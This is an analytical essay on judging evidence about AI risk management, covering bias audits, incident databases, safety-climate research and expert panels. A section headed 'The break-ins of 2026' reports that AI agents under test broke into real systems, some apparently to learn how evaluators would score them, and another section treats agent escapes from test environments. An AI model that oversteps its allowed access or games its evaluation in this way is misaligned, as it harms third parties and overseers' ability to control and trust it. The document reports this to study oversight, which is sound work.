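An employer in New York can post a bias audit that contains little or none of its own data. Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. But employers often use a tool differently: one might reject the bottom 10% of applicants and another the bottom 80%, with very different effects on each group. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may explain the matches, but a reader can't tell how any one of these companies treats its applicants.

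Some auditors used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result whatever the tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias.

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client. Three firms produced 56% of the reports in the collection. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a failing result. Employers might have withheld the failures, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient. Similarly, the Safety Index's reviewers questioned the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind because the companies offered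 to pay the testers.

Nonprofit examiners can also have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write the framework of the company G42, which then came third in SaferAI's scoring. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

Auditors often lack access to the information they need. Most employers lease hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor normally has the vendor's training data. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't settle whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

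The criteria can also be too narrow. Local Law 144 covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could pass. Other criteria mainly measure paperwork. Stelling and colleagues give credit for a commitment to set danger thresholds even if the company sets them too high to be useful. They also note that a company with strong private practices and a short document would score badly.

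Many organizations never appear in the results. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of this software screens applicants automatically, but the law wouldn't cover all of it. Gerchick and colleagues also found that only 13 of the 25 audit reports for 2023 had a counterpart for 2024, although the law requires an audit every year.

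### Comparing polls with audits

The findings of audits and graded assessments are mostly consistent with the panel's view. The panelists thought that organizations were falling short on AI risk, and examiners found incomplete bias audits, vague safety frameworks and declining disclosure. But most of the panel's statements covered every organization that uses AI, while the indexes cover about a dozen developers each and Local Law 144 covers employers in one city. The comparison can also depend on which examiner one believes. The city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, which on its own would have contradicted the panel.

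Audits also tend to be negative, because an examiner with 65 criteria will almost always find something missing. Auditors can report exactly what is missing, but somebody still has to decide how much risk management is enough.

The audits are most useful for testing particular comments by panelists. The pooled bias audits illustrate the lack of tailored testing that Philip Dawson of Armilla AI complained about, and they include the names of the employers and the tool. The framework scoring gives some support to Ryan Carrier's complaint about undisclosed residual risk. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether the remaining risk was within a company's own limits. In both cases the examiners identified the firm, the control and the size of the gap, which the panel's percentages don't show.

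Panelists can notice things that auditors don't look for. Auditors work from existing criteria, and New York City, which passed its law in late 2021, didn't put it into effect until July 2023. Generative AI became widely used in that time, and the magazine could ask its panel about the new tools within months. Panelists can also describe organizations that no auditor has visited and point out when the criteria themselves are wrong.

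Some problems are also hard to see from inside a single company, such as the shortage of AI governance and risk experts that Ellen Nielsen of Chevron described. An auditor might blame a company for leaving a risk job vacant for a year, even though every competitor was trying to hire the same few people.

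## What incident rates show and whether opinion surveys predict them

An auditor can find a missing control before anyone is harmed, but a company with every control in place can still have an accident. An assessment of whether AI risk management works should therefore also include how often things go wrong. An incident rate measures this by dividing the number of harmful or near-harmful events by the amount of exposure, such as the number of systems in use or hours of operation.

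To calculate an incident rate, an organisation has to define incidents, detect them, report them and measure exposure. The retailer with the refund chatbot has to decide whether every wrong answer is an incident or only those that cost someone money. Somebody has to notice the wrong answers and tell whoever keeps the count. The retailer also needs to know how many questions the chatbot answered. If it gave 200 wrong answers to 10,000 questions in January and 300 to 30,000 in February, its error rate fell from 2% to 1% even though the number of wrong answers rose.

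People often compare the number of AI failures from different kinds of tools without accounting for exposure, or how much each kind is used. In 2023, BCG announced that 55% of AI failures came from third-party tools. But 53% of the organizations in its survey with MIT Sloan Management Review used only third-party tools, and many of the rest used them alongside other tools. Third-party tools could therefore cause more than half the failures even if they were no riskier than others.

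Driverless cars come closest to having all four, and hardly any other use of AI has records as good. An injury crash is fairly easy to define and hard to miss, US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the cars record their mileage. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles.

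### What the AI incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors decide which cases to include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the database's total at 362 for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while TechRound gives 346 for 2025. The editors keep adding older cases, so a year's total depends on when someone looks it up.

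The database has grown faster in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November to January. But at least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The editor, Daniel Atherton, had come across manipulated videos around an election there and then searched the local news for earlier cases. Without those 15, the increase would be 23% instead of 37%. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries also describe old events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

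Many of the 148 entries have little to do with how well organizations manage AI. Scams and fraud account for 27, political influence for 25 and sexual images for 12. Most of these involve people using AI to deceive or abuse others. Better safeguards at AI developers might prevent some of them, but better risk management at every bank and retailer would barely change the count.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect cases from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. In mid-September, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had a running total of about 17,629, including "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Another copy of the page, with a slightly newer entry, shows a lower total of about 17,048, so the total isn't stable. Eight of the 17 newest entries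 on the first copy were hazards. One was a speech by China's minister of state security, and two were about the same call by AI company leaders to slow development.

The AI Index relies on these two databases and also reports a McKinsey survey of business leaders. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said their organization had experienced an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Unlike the databases, this survey has a denominator, although an organization with one chatbot counts as much as one with 500 AI systems.

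| Source | Recent figure | Definition | Detection | Reporting | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 362 incidents in 2025 | Yes, applied by editors | Only what somebody noticed | Voluntary, with a bias towards English-language news | None |
| OECD monitor | About 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026 | Yes, but software applies it and the total includes warnings | Only what somebody noticed | Only what reached the news | None |
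| McKinsey survey in the AI Index | 8% of organizations in 2025 | Yes, and it requires actual harm | Only what the respondent knew about | Depends on candor | Organizations, but not systems or hours of use |

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is a kind of incident rate, but it uses the volume of AI news to measure exposure, and that volume can grow much faster or more slowly than AI use.

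### How counts follow search effort

The number of known software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, can rise quickly when people look harder for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer, but about twice the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

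Programmers can't have doubled the number of flaws in the world's software in a year. Many of the new entries are for flaws in old code, and researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through that code. The count also rose because more organizations are now allowed to register vulnerabilities, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws doubled, from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited also doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. If searchers had added only flaws that attackers ignored, the share would have halved.

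Other counts show a smaller rise in exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 67% higher than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%.

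So attacks probably increased, though by most of these measures they increased less than the number of published flaws did. Nobody can make a similar comparison for AI incidents, because there is no second count. The AI Incident Database's total rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. Some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and some from wider interest in its failures, but the total alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

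### When better management finds more failures

Good management can also raise the number of recorded incidents. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight hospital nursing units. She had expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors, but they recorded higher error rates, probably because their nurses felt safer reporting mistakes.

With AI too, more checking seems to uncover more lapses. In BCG's 2023 survey, 51% of organizations that used seven methods of checking third-party tools had found lapses, compared with 24% of those that used three. The more careful organizations might also have bought riskier tools, but the simplest explanation is that they looked harder. A fifth of the organizations that used third-party tools didn't evaluate the tools' risks at all.

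Suppose one company has 100 AI failures a year and detects 25% of them, while another has 60 and detects 50%. The second company has 40% fewer failures but reports 30, while the first reports 25. Ranking them by reported failures would put them in the wrong order.

Managers also can't count failures in systems they don't know about. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2023), in *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, mention three Samsung employees who leaked confidential information by typing it into ChatGPT. Samsung found out, but a company that didn't know its staff used ChatGPT could have the same kind of leak and honestly report none.

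### What a clean record shows

When no accidents have occurred, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on the accident rate. If each of *n* trials has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of no accidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no accidents would be less than 5%.

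Suppose an AI developer has run 300 security tests of AI agents and no agent has escaped the test environment. The true escape rate could still be as high as 3/300, or one in 100 tests. If the developer would notice only half of all escapes, this upper limit doubles to one in 50. Showing that escapes happen less than once in 100,000 tests would take 300,000 tests without an escape.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that *p* stays the same, and neither assumption is safe for AI. A developer that replaces its model every few months may learn little about the new one from 300 tests of the old one. A clean record is therefore decent evidence about small, frequent failures, such as wrong refunds, but very poor evidence about rare disasters.

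### Do mature programs have fewer failures?

Most of the panel's statements are too vague to compare with incident data. The one that comes closest to being testable this way is the claim that mature responsible AI programs minimize failures, which 85% of panelists endorsed in the MIT Sloan Management Review poll. If the panelists are right, companies with such programs should have fewer failures than similar companies without them.

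The 70% of survey respondents who acknowledged an AI failure can't be used to test the claim, because they came from companies both with and without mature programs. The figure is also much higher than others from the same partnership. BCG announced in 2022 that "nearly a quarter" of the executives surveyed had reported a failure, although its definition included "mere lapses in technical performance". In the 2023 survey, the share reporting a failure was 32% for organizations whose use of AI was subject to certain regulations and 38% for the others. The publications don't explain the discrepancy, so it would be unwise to rely on the 70% figure.

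The 2022 survey has a more useful comparison. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, by Mills, Singer and colleagues, reports that companies that scaled up responsible AI ahead of AI itself had nearly 30% fewer failures. But this could be because they had fewer AI systems. If these companies had 70 systems each and the others had 100, they would have 30% fewer failures even if every system was equally likely to fail.

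Steven Mills described the comparison differently to CIO Dive. He said companies with mature AI and a leading responsible AI program had 30% fewer failures than companies with mature AI alone. This comparison is fairer because both groups use a lot of AI, though they may still run different numbers of systems.

Differences in detection can't easily explain the 30% gap. Companies with better programs should notice more of their failures and so tend to report more, which means the true gap may be larger. Mills and colleagues also found that failures at companies that prioritized responsible AI came to light sooner and did less damage, as one would expect if they were watching more closely.

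A bigger problem is that the same executives described both the programs and the failures. Someone who wants the company to look good may exaggerate the program and underreport failures. Companies with strong programs may also be better run in general, and might have had fewer failures even without the programs.

Executives' opinions about the effect of their own policies are even weaker evidence. In the McKinsey survey, 25% of respondents in 2025 credited responsible AI policies with reducing incidents, up from 17% the year before, yet only 8% said they had experienced an incident. Some of the 25% may have been comparing the present with a time when they had more incidents, but others were probably guessing.

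Overall, the surveys modestly support the panelists' view that mature programs reduce failures. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected in the magazine to the stronger claim that they "minimize" failures, arguing that systems can still fail because of poorly chosen goals or problems connecting them to other systems. Jaya Kolhatkar, chief data officer at Hulu, wanted programs to include "a mechanism that catches failures faster". A company that followed this advice might well report more failures the next year because it would catch more of them.

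### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organizations' computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluators would score the test.

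*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

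These cases are hard to turn into a rate. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700. The number of comparable tests that ended without a break-in is not public, so there is no measure of exposure. A single OECD entry from September 14 covers both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so together they count as much in the total as the Chinese minister's speech. Several AI agent cases from late July came too late for Atherton's roundup.

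No statement in the magazine's series pointed to anything like this. The dissatisfaction with risk management that 62% expressed in 2024 would fit nearly any accident, including a bank's chatbot leaking customer data, so it gave no warning of this one in particular. In 2025 the panel considered whether AI agents call for new management approaches, which was the right kind of system, but the question was about how to manage agents, not whether developers could keep them inside a test.

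The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues on what AI developers should do came closer. One of its 50 statements was that developers should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by keeping them off outside networks. That statement named a control that failed three years later, although the experts who agreed with it weren't predicting a break-in. Readers could have asked the companies whether they had that control and how they tested it.

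### Opinions and accidents in other industries

Researchers have much better data on accidents in factories, building sites and hospitals than on accidents involving AI, and they have used it to test whether opinions predict accidents. They mostly study safety climate, workers' shared perception of how much safety matters at their workplace. In a questionnaire, they might ask workers whether managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard, or ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule.

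Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies. The correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −.39, so groups that rated their safety climate more highly tended to have fewer of them. The two measures share about 15% of their variation (the square of the correlation). For individual workers' perceptions, the correlation was only −.14, which means about 2% of the variation is shared. Averaging a group's answers probably strengthens the correlation because it reduces the effect of one worker's bad mood or unusual reading of a question.

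Accidents can also change opinions. A worker who sees a colleague get hurt may decide that managers don't care about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies in which the injuries came after the survey from those in which they came before. For the climate of whole organizations, opinions predicted later injuries (a correlation of −.24) slightly less well than injuries predicted later opinions (−.29).

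Beus and colleagues also found that surveys predicted injuries less well as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Some questionnaires inflated the results by including questions that weren't about safety climate. The most reliable predictor was how committed workers thought management was to safety.

Underreporting may hide part of the relationship between workers' opinions and injury rates. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records. Companies whose workers rated the safety climate as poor had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies rated as good. At those rates, a poorly rated company with 100 injuries would log 19, while a well-rated one with 40 would log about 21. The workers' opinions would then show which company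 was safer better than the official logs would.

Hospital studies have found similar but less consistent results. *Exploring Relationships Between Hospital Patient Safety Culture and Adverse Events* (Mardon, Khanna and colleagues, 2010) studied 179 US hospitals. Those where staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to have fewer complications, but only seven of the 15 relationships tested were statistically significant.

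*Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (2009), by Sara Singer and colleagues, compared frontline staff's and senior managers' opinions of the safety climate at 91 hospitals. Where frontline staff saw a better safety climate, patients' records showed a lower risk of possible safety problems. Senior managers' opinions didn't predict this risk. This result is discouraging for surveys of AI executives, and for a panel with many members who lead AI programs and few who test or repair AI systems every day.

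### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 people, and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The rig, which belonged to Transocean and was drilling for BP, had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to recognize this record.

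The record was evidence about falls, crushed fingers and dropped tools, but preventing a blowout depends on other things, such as the cement that seals the well and how the crew interprets pressure tests. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker warned BP in 2007 that it had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

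Seven years without a blowout is also weak evidence of how likely one was. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 35% on the yearly probability. (The rule of three gives 43%, but it is a poor approximation for so few trials.) Nobody thinks the true figure was that high, but the reasons to believe it was lower come from other rigs and from engineering.

*Deep Water* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) reports that reviewers hired by Transocean surveyed the crew from March 12 to 16, about five weeks before the disaster. About 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt that there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. The reviewers also warned that frontline crews might wrongly believe they knew about all the hazards.

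This is easy to overstate in hindsight. The reviewers also judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", so a manager who read the results in April might have felt reassured. They also visited three other Transocean rigs, none of which exploded. Unless the crews there were much less worried, the survey wouldn't have shown which rig was in danger. It also couldn't have revealed the immediate cause, because workers didn't pump the cement that failed until the night before the explosion.

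The survey was more useful as a check on the injury record. If nearly half the crew thought colleagues were afraid to report unsafe situations, managers had reason to doubt that the record was as good as it looked, and they could have acted on that doubt without knowing anything about the cement.

### Why the AI panel is different

The workers in these studies described places where they worked every day. They could see whether a supervisor ignored a hazard. Many people described the same site, so researchers could average their answers. The AI panelists judged "organizations" in general, most of which they had never seen.

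The studies also produced a score for each site, which researchers could compare with that site's accidents. The AI panel doesn't rate individual organizations, so nobody could make that comparison even with perfect incident records.

A survey of AI staff could avoid both problems. Researchers could ask engineers and testers at 100 companies whether managers delay a launch when a test fails and whether people can report a problem without hurting their careers. They could then count each company's incidents over the next year, using records that the respondents don't control, and divide by the number of AI systems it has in use. If the results resembled those from other industries, the answers would predict some of the differences in incident rates between companies but would not predict well when and where a rare disaster would happen.

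## How far a poll result should move a belief

A reader with a poll, an audit and an incident count has to decide how much weight to give each one. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the result was equally probable either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

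To use the ratio, a reader states a belief as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio. A 50% belief is odds of 1 to 1, and odds of *x* to 1 convert back to a probability of *x*/(*x* + 1).

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that most companies with more than 10,000 employees fail to test every AI system before launch. A panel then votes on whether these companies' testing is sufficient, and a majority says "insufficient". Suppose a majority would say this with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The 0.6 is high because the panel's members usually criticize companies. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the reader should move from 50% to 60%.

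An auditor inspects a random sample of the same companies and reports that most of them fall short. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, since the sample could be unrepresentative or the auditor could be mistaken. The ratio is 4, which would raise the same reader's belief in the claim from 50% to 80%.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | 50% becomes |
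|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel majority says "insufficient" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Audit reports that most fall short | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Both, if independent | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% |
| Both, if the panelists repeat the audit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

When the claim is true, the panel is more likely than the auditor to report a problem. A report of a problem from the auditor is still much better evidence, because the auditor seldom reports one when the claim is false.

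The reader can multiply the two ratios only if the panel's vote doesn't depend on the audit once we know whether the claim is true. If the panelists had read the audit and adopted its conclusion, their vote would add nothing and the reader should stay at 80%. In a less extreme case, panelists who have read the audit would say "insufficient" with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Their vote would then have a ratio of about 1.06 and take the reader from 80% to 81%. Reading the audit probably made the panelists better informed, but their vote adds little for a reader who already has the audit.

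The same panel would be much more persuasive if it judged companies' risk management sufficient. Assume that the panel always produces a majority. It would then say "sufficient" with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4 against the claim. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance should drop to 20%. A favorable verdict from a panel that usually criticizes companies is therefore as strong a piece of evidence as the audit, though it will be rare.

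For a reader at 50%, the panel has a 75% chance of answering "insufficient", which would raise the belief by 10 percentage points, and a 25% chance of answering "sufficient", which would lower it by 30. The average change is zero, as it should be, because a reader who expected the poll to raise their belief could raise it without waiting for the result.

Readers who start with different beliefs will still differ afterwards. The critical vote moves one reader from 20% to 27% and another from 80% to 86%.

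### Estimating the numbers from past votes

A reader can look up how often a panel has given the critical answer before. That share combines polls in which the claim was true with polls in which it was false, so it limits, but doesn't determine, how many times more likely the panel is to give that answer when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose that half of all claims of this kind are true, and that the panel has produced a critical majority in 75% of its polls. The probability of a critical majority when the claim is true and the probability when it is false must then average 0.75. They could be 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example, or both 0.75, in which case the vote should not change the belief at all. The ratio is highest when they are 1 and 0.5, and a critical majority then doubles the odds that the claim is true.

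| Share of past polls with a critical majority | Highest possible ratio | 50% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 83% |
| 75% | 2 | 67% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A panel that has never called practice adequate is in the last row, and its next critical verdict should barely change anyone's belief. The exception is that practice may have been inadequate every time, in which case the panel has always been right. Its record then includes no verdict on good practice, so nobody can estimate the second probability from that record. Readers need other evidence, such as whether the panelists have named something that would satisfy them.

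The AI panel has voted four times directly on what organizations do about AI risk. A majority was critical on generative AI and on risk management, and possibly on investment. The panel came closest to calling practice adequate in MIT Sloan Management Review's poll on third-party tools, where half gave the favorable answer. Two or three critical majorities in four polls could come from a useful panel or a useless one. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the 2024 result, but that is a guess.

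The magazine also publishes individual voting histories, which are a better guide to how a panelist tends to vote if the votes are sorted by what they imply about companies rather than by "agree" or "disagree". Sanjay Sarma, the MIT engineer who wanted to see AI on companies' heat maps, disagreed with all four 2024 statements on his page. One of them was that companies should have to tell customers about their use of AI, so by disagreeing he was asking less of companies. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that the answer depended on the use, and he was reluctant to require disclosure without naming the harms it was meant to prevent. His four disagreements therefore don't establish that he is a habitual critic of companies, and he may just dislike sweeping statements.

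### What a panel can tell a reader

Panels are good sources on what practitioners worry about and which obstacles they see. In 2024, Idoia Salazar of OdiseIA told MIT Sloan Management Review that organizations lacked widely accepted standards for assessing AI risk, and Franziska Weindauer of TÜV AI.Lab also pointed to missing frameworks and guidelines. Salazar and others mentioned a shortage of expertise. These obstacles have different remedies, since a government can publish a standard fairly quickly but can't train thousands of specialists in a year. An official choosing between those remedies could learn from the comments even if the 62% had a likelihood ratio of 1.

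Panels also show where informed people disagree. Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova told MIT Sloan Management Review that AI's risks are "in many ways unique", while David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation thought most were not specific to AI. David Polgar of the nonprofit All Tech Is Human argued that treating generative AI as mysteriously new can paralyze organizations that face familiar problems, such as copyright and false advertising. This disagreement affects whether a company should build a separate AI risk team or give the work to the teams it already has.

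A panel could show whether opinion is changing, but only if the same people answer the same statement twice. Suppose 20 panelists answer a statement twice, a year apart, and nine change sides, eight of them from "sufficient" to "insufficient". If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time, so even a small panel can detect a large shift. The AI panel hasn't repeated its statements in this way. The executive surveys have a similar problem, because BCG surveyed different individuals in 2022 and 2023.

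A panel of this kind can't show how many companies fall short, by how much, or how likely harm is. A survey of organizations at least addresses the first question. In 2025, 85% of 1,221 respondents told BCG that they were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% who reported having a program in 2022. The share with "fully mature" frameworks rose from 16% to 25%. BCG called this a slight increase, although the share grew by more than half. Respondents were describing their own organizations, and BCG decided what counted as mature. Even so, readers can learn from the survey, but not from the panel's votes, that programs spread faster than they matured and that testing was often underdeveloped or missing.

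### Are the comments worth more than the votes?

There is a good case for ignoring the percentages and reading only the comments, because a comment, unlike a vote of "agree", can contain a claim that someone can check. In 2023, Philip Dawson of Armilla AI told MIT Sloan Management Review that most enterprises "do not subject AI vendors or their products to risk assessments". But in the magazine's executive survey that year, only a fifth of the organizations that used third-party tools said they did not evaluate the tools' risks. Dawson may have had a stricter standard for an assessment than the executives did, or the executives may have exaggerated. A researcher could settle the question by asking companies for their assessments.

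Comments also reveal more about a panelist's tendencies than votes do. In three votes on organizations' practice in 2023, Dawson gave one favorable answer, one unfavorable answer and one midpoint answer. His votes look balanced, but he described serious gaps in all three comments.

But readers usually see only part of a comment. The magazine's article featured Dawson's complaint about tailored assessments, which made his "agree" on third-party tools look odd. In his full comment, he first says that programs "do help enterprises assess and manage the risks", though often only after the tools are in use. The article on investment quoted his remark about companies playing catch-up but left out his observation that they were "rapidly expanding their investments". His "agree" and his midpoint answer on investment both make sense when the omitted remarks are included.

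Comments are also hard to add up. Ten panelists may mention a shortage of experts because it is the worst problem or because it is the easiest one to think of, and a reader may remember a vivid comment longer than a typical one. The votes are a crude check on this, since they also count the panelists whose comments a reader forgets. A reader can best use the comments to find out what might be wrong and the votes to see whether a handful of the panelists or most of them are critical.

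### Better questions

The easiest way to improve the poll's claims is to name the organizations and the standard, as the claim about testing before launch does. Answer options written for each claim, in place of agree-or-disagree, are probably worth using too.

If a random half of the panel were given the opposite statement, averaging the results from the two halves would cancel out acquiescence (the habit of agreeing), though the panel is too small to measure how strong that habit is. Suppose 60% of panelists think testing is insufficient, and acquiescence adds five points to agreement with either statement. Then 65% of one half would agree that testing is insufficient, and 55% of the other half would disagree that it is sufficient. The average is the correct 60%, apart from small-sample noise.

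A bigger change would be to ask for numbers. Panelists could estimate what share of these companies will be testing every system next year, and the organizers could score the estimates against an audit. In the present format, a panelist who expects 10% and one who expects 45% would both say "insufficient", although they disagree widely about how bad things are.

### Weighting experts by test questions

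When experts give numerical estimates, the organizers can give more weight to those who estimate well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for problems where data are scarce, such as the risk from a volcano. Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the organizers know but the experts don't.

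For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. With ten calibration questions, about nine true values should fall inside the ranges. If only five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since an expert whose ranges really had a 90% chance of being right would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time. The method also gives higher scores for narrower ranges, because a range of 0% to 100% would always contain the true percentage but provide no information. An expert's weight depends on both accuracy and narrowness, and experts with poor accuracy can get a weight of zero.

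Suppose three experts estimate that 20%, 30% and 60% of companies test every system. With equal weights, their estimates average 37%. If the experts instead get weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, based on their scores on the calibration questions, the average is 23%.

Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, although the organizers had picked them for their knowledge. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than equal weighting, and it did better in all but one of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weighting because it used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge them. A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Performance weighting has generally done well in such tests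 too, but it doesn't always beat equal weighting. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 newer studies and noted that barriers to measuring experts' performance remain despite wide interest in validation.

The AI panel's organizers could take calibration questions from audits that are about to come out. Before the New York hiring audits were published, for example, they could have asked panelists what share would have at least one impact ratio below 0.8 (the answer was 53%). It is hard to find questions close enough to the panel's real question, since someone who knows how hiring tools perform may know nothing about security testing.

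### What Delphi rounds add

Delphi studies, which let experts revise their answers between rounds, have a fairly good record. According to *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of experiments, Delphi groups did better than simple averages of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They didn't consistently beat other structured methods, so the gain may come from using any sensible procedure rather than Delphi in particular. The review also warned that the laboratory versions differed from the original method, for example in how much the participants knew and what feedback they received.

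The rounds are most useful for correcting an individual panelist's mistake, such as confusing the deadlines in the EU AI Act. They help less when everyone shares the error, because panelists who see others repeat their opinion will probably become surer of it.

### The MIT FutureTech study

The Delphi study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, is the best recent example of these methods applied to AI. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. In the later rounds, the questionnaire came filled in with their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

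Experts qualified with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria measure experience, and the study had no calibration questions to test accuracy. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants' nominations, and 163 (20%) of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

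The headline figures include a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. How far that number should move a reader depends on what the same experts would have said if the risk were low. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues think experts may be especially concerned about those. The researchers also cite evidence that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but even a forecast of 2.2% would be within an order of magnitude of 21.5%.

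Comparisons between risks should be more reliable than the individual figures, because general pessimism would raise every figure. But different experts rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 for each. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and AI-driven concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap so much that the order of the two could easily be wrong. The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

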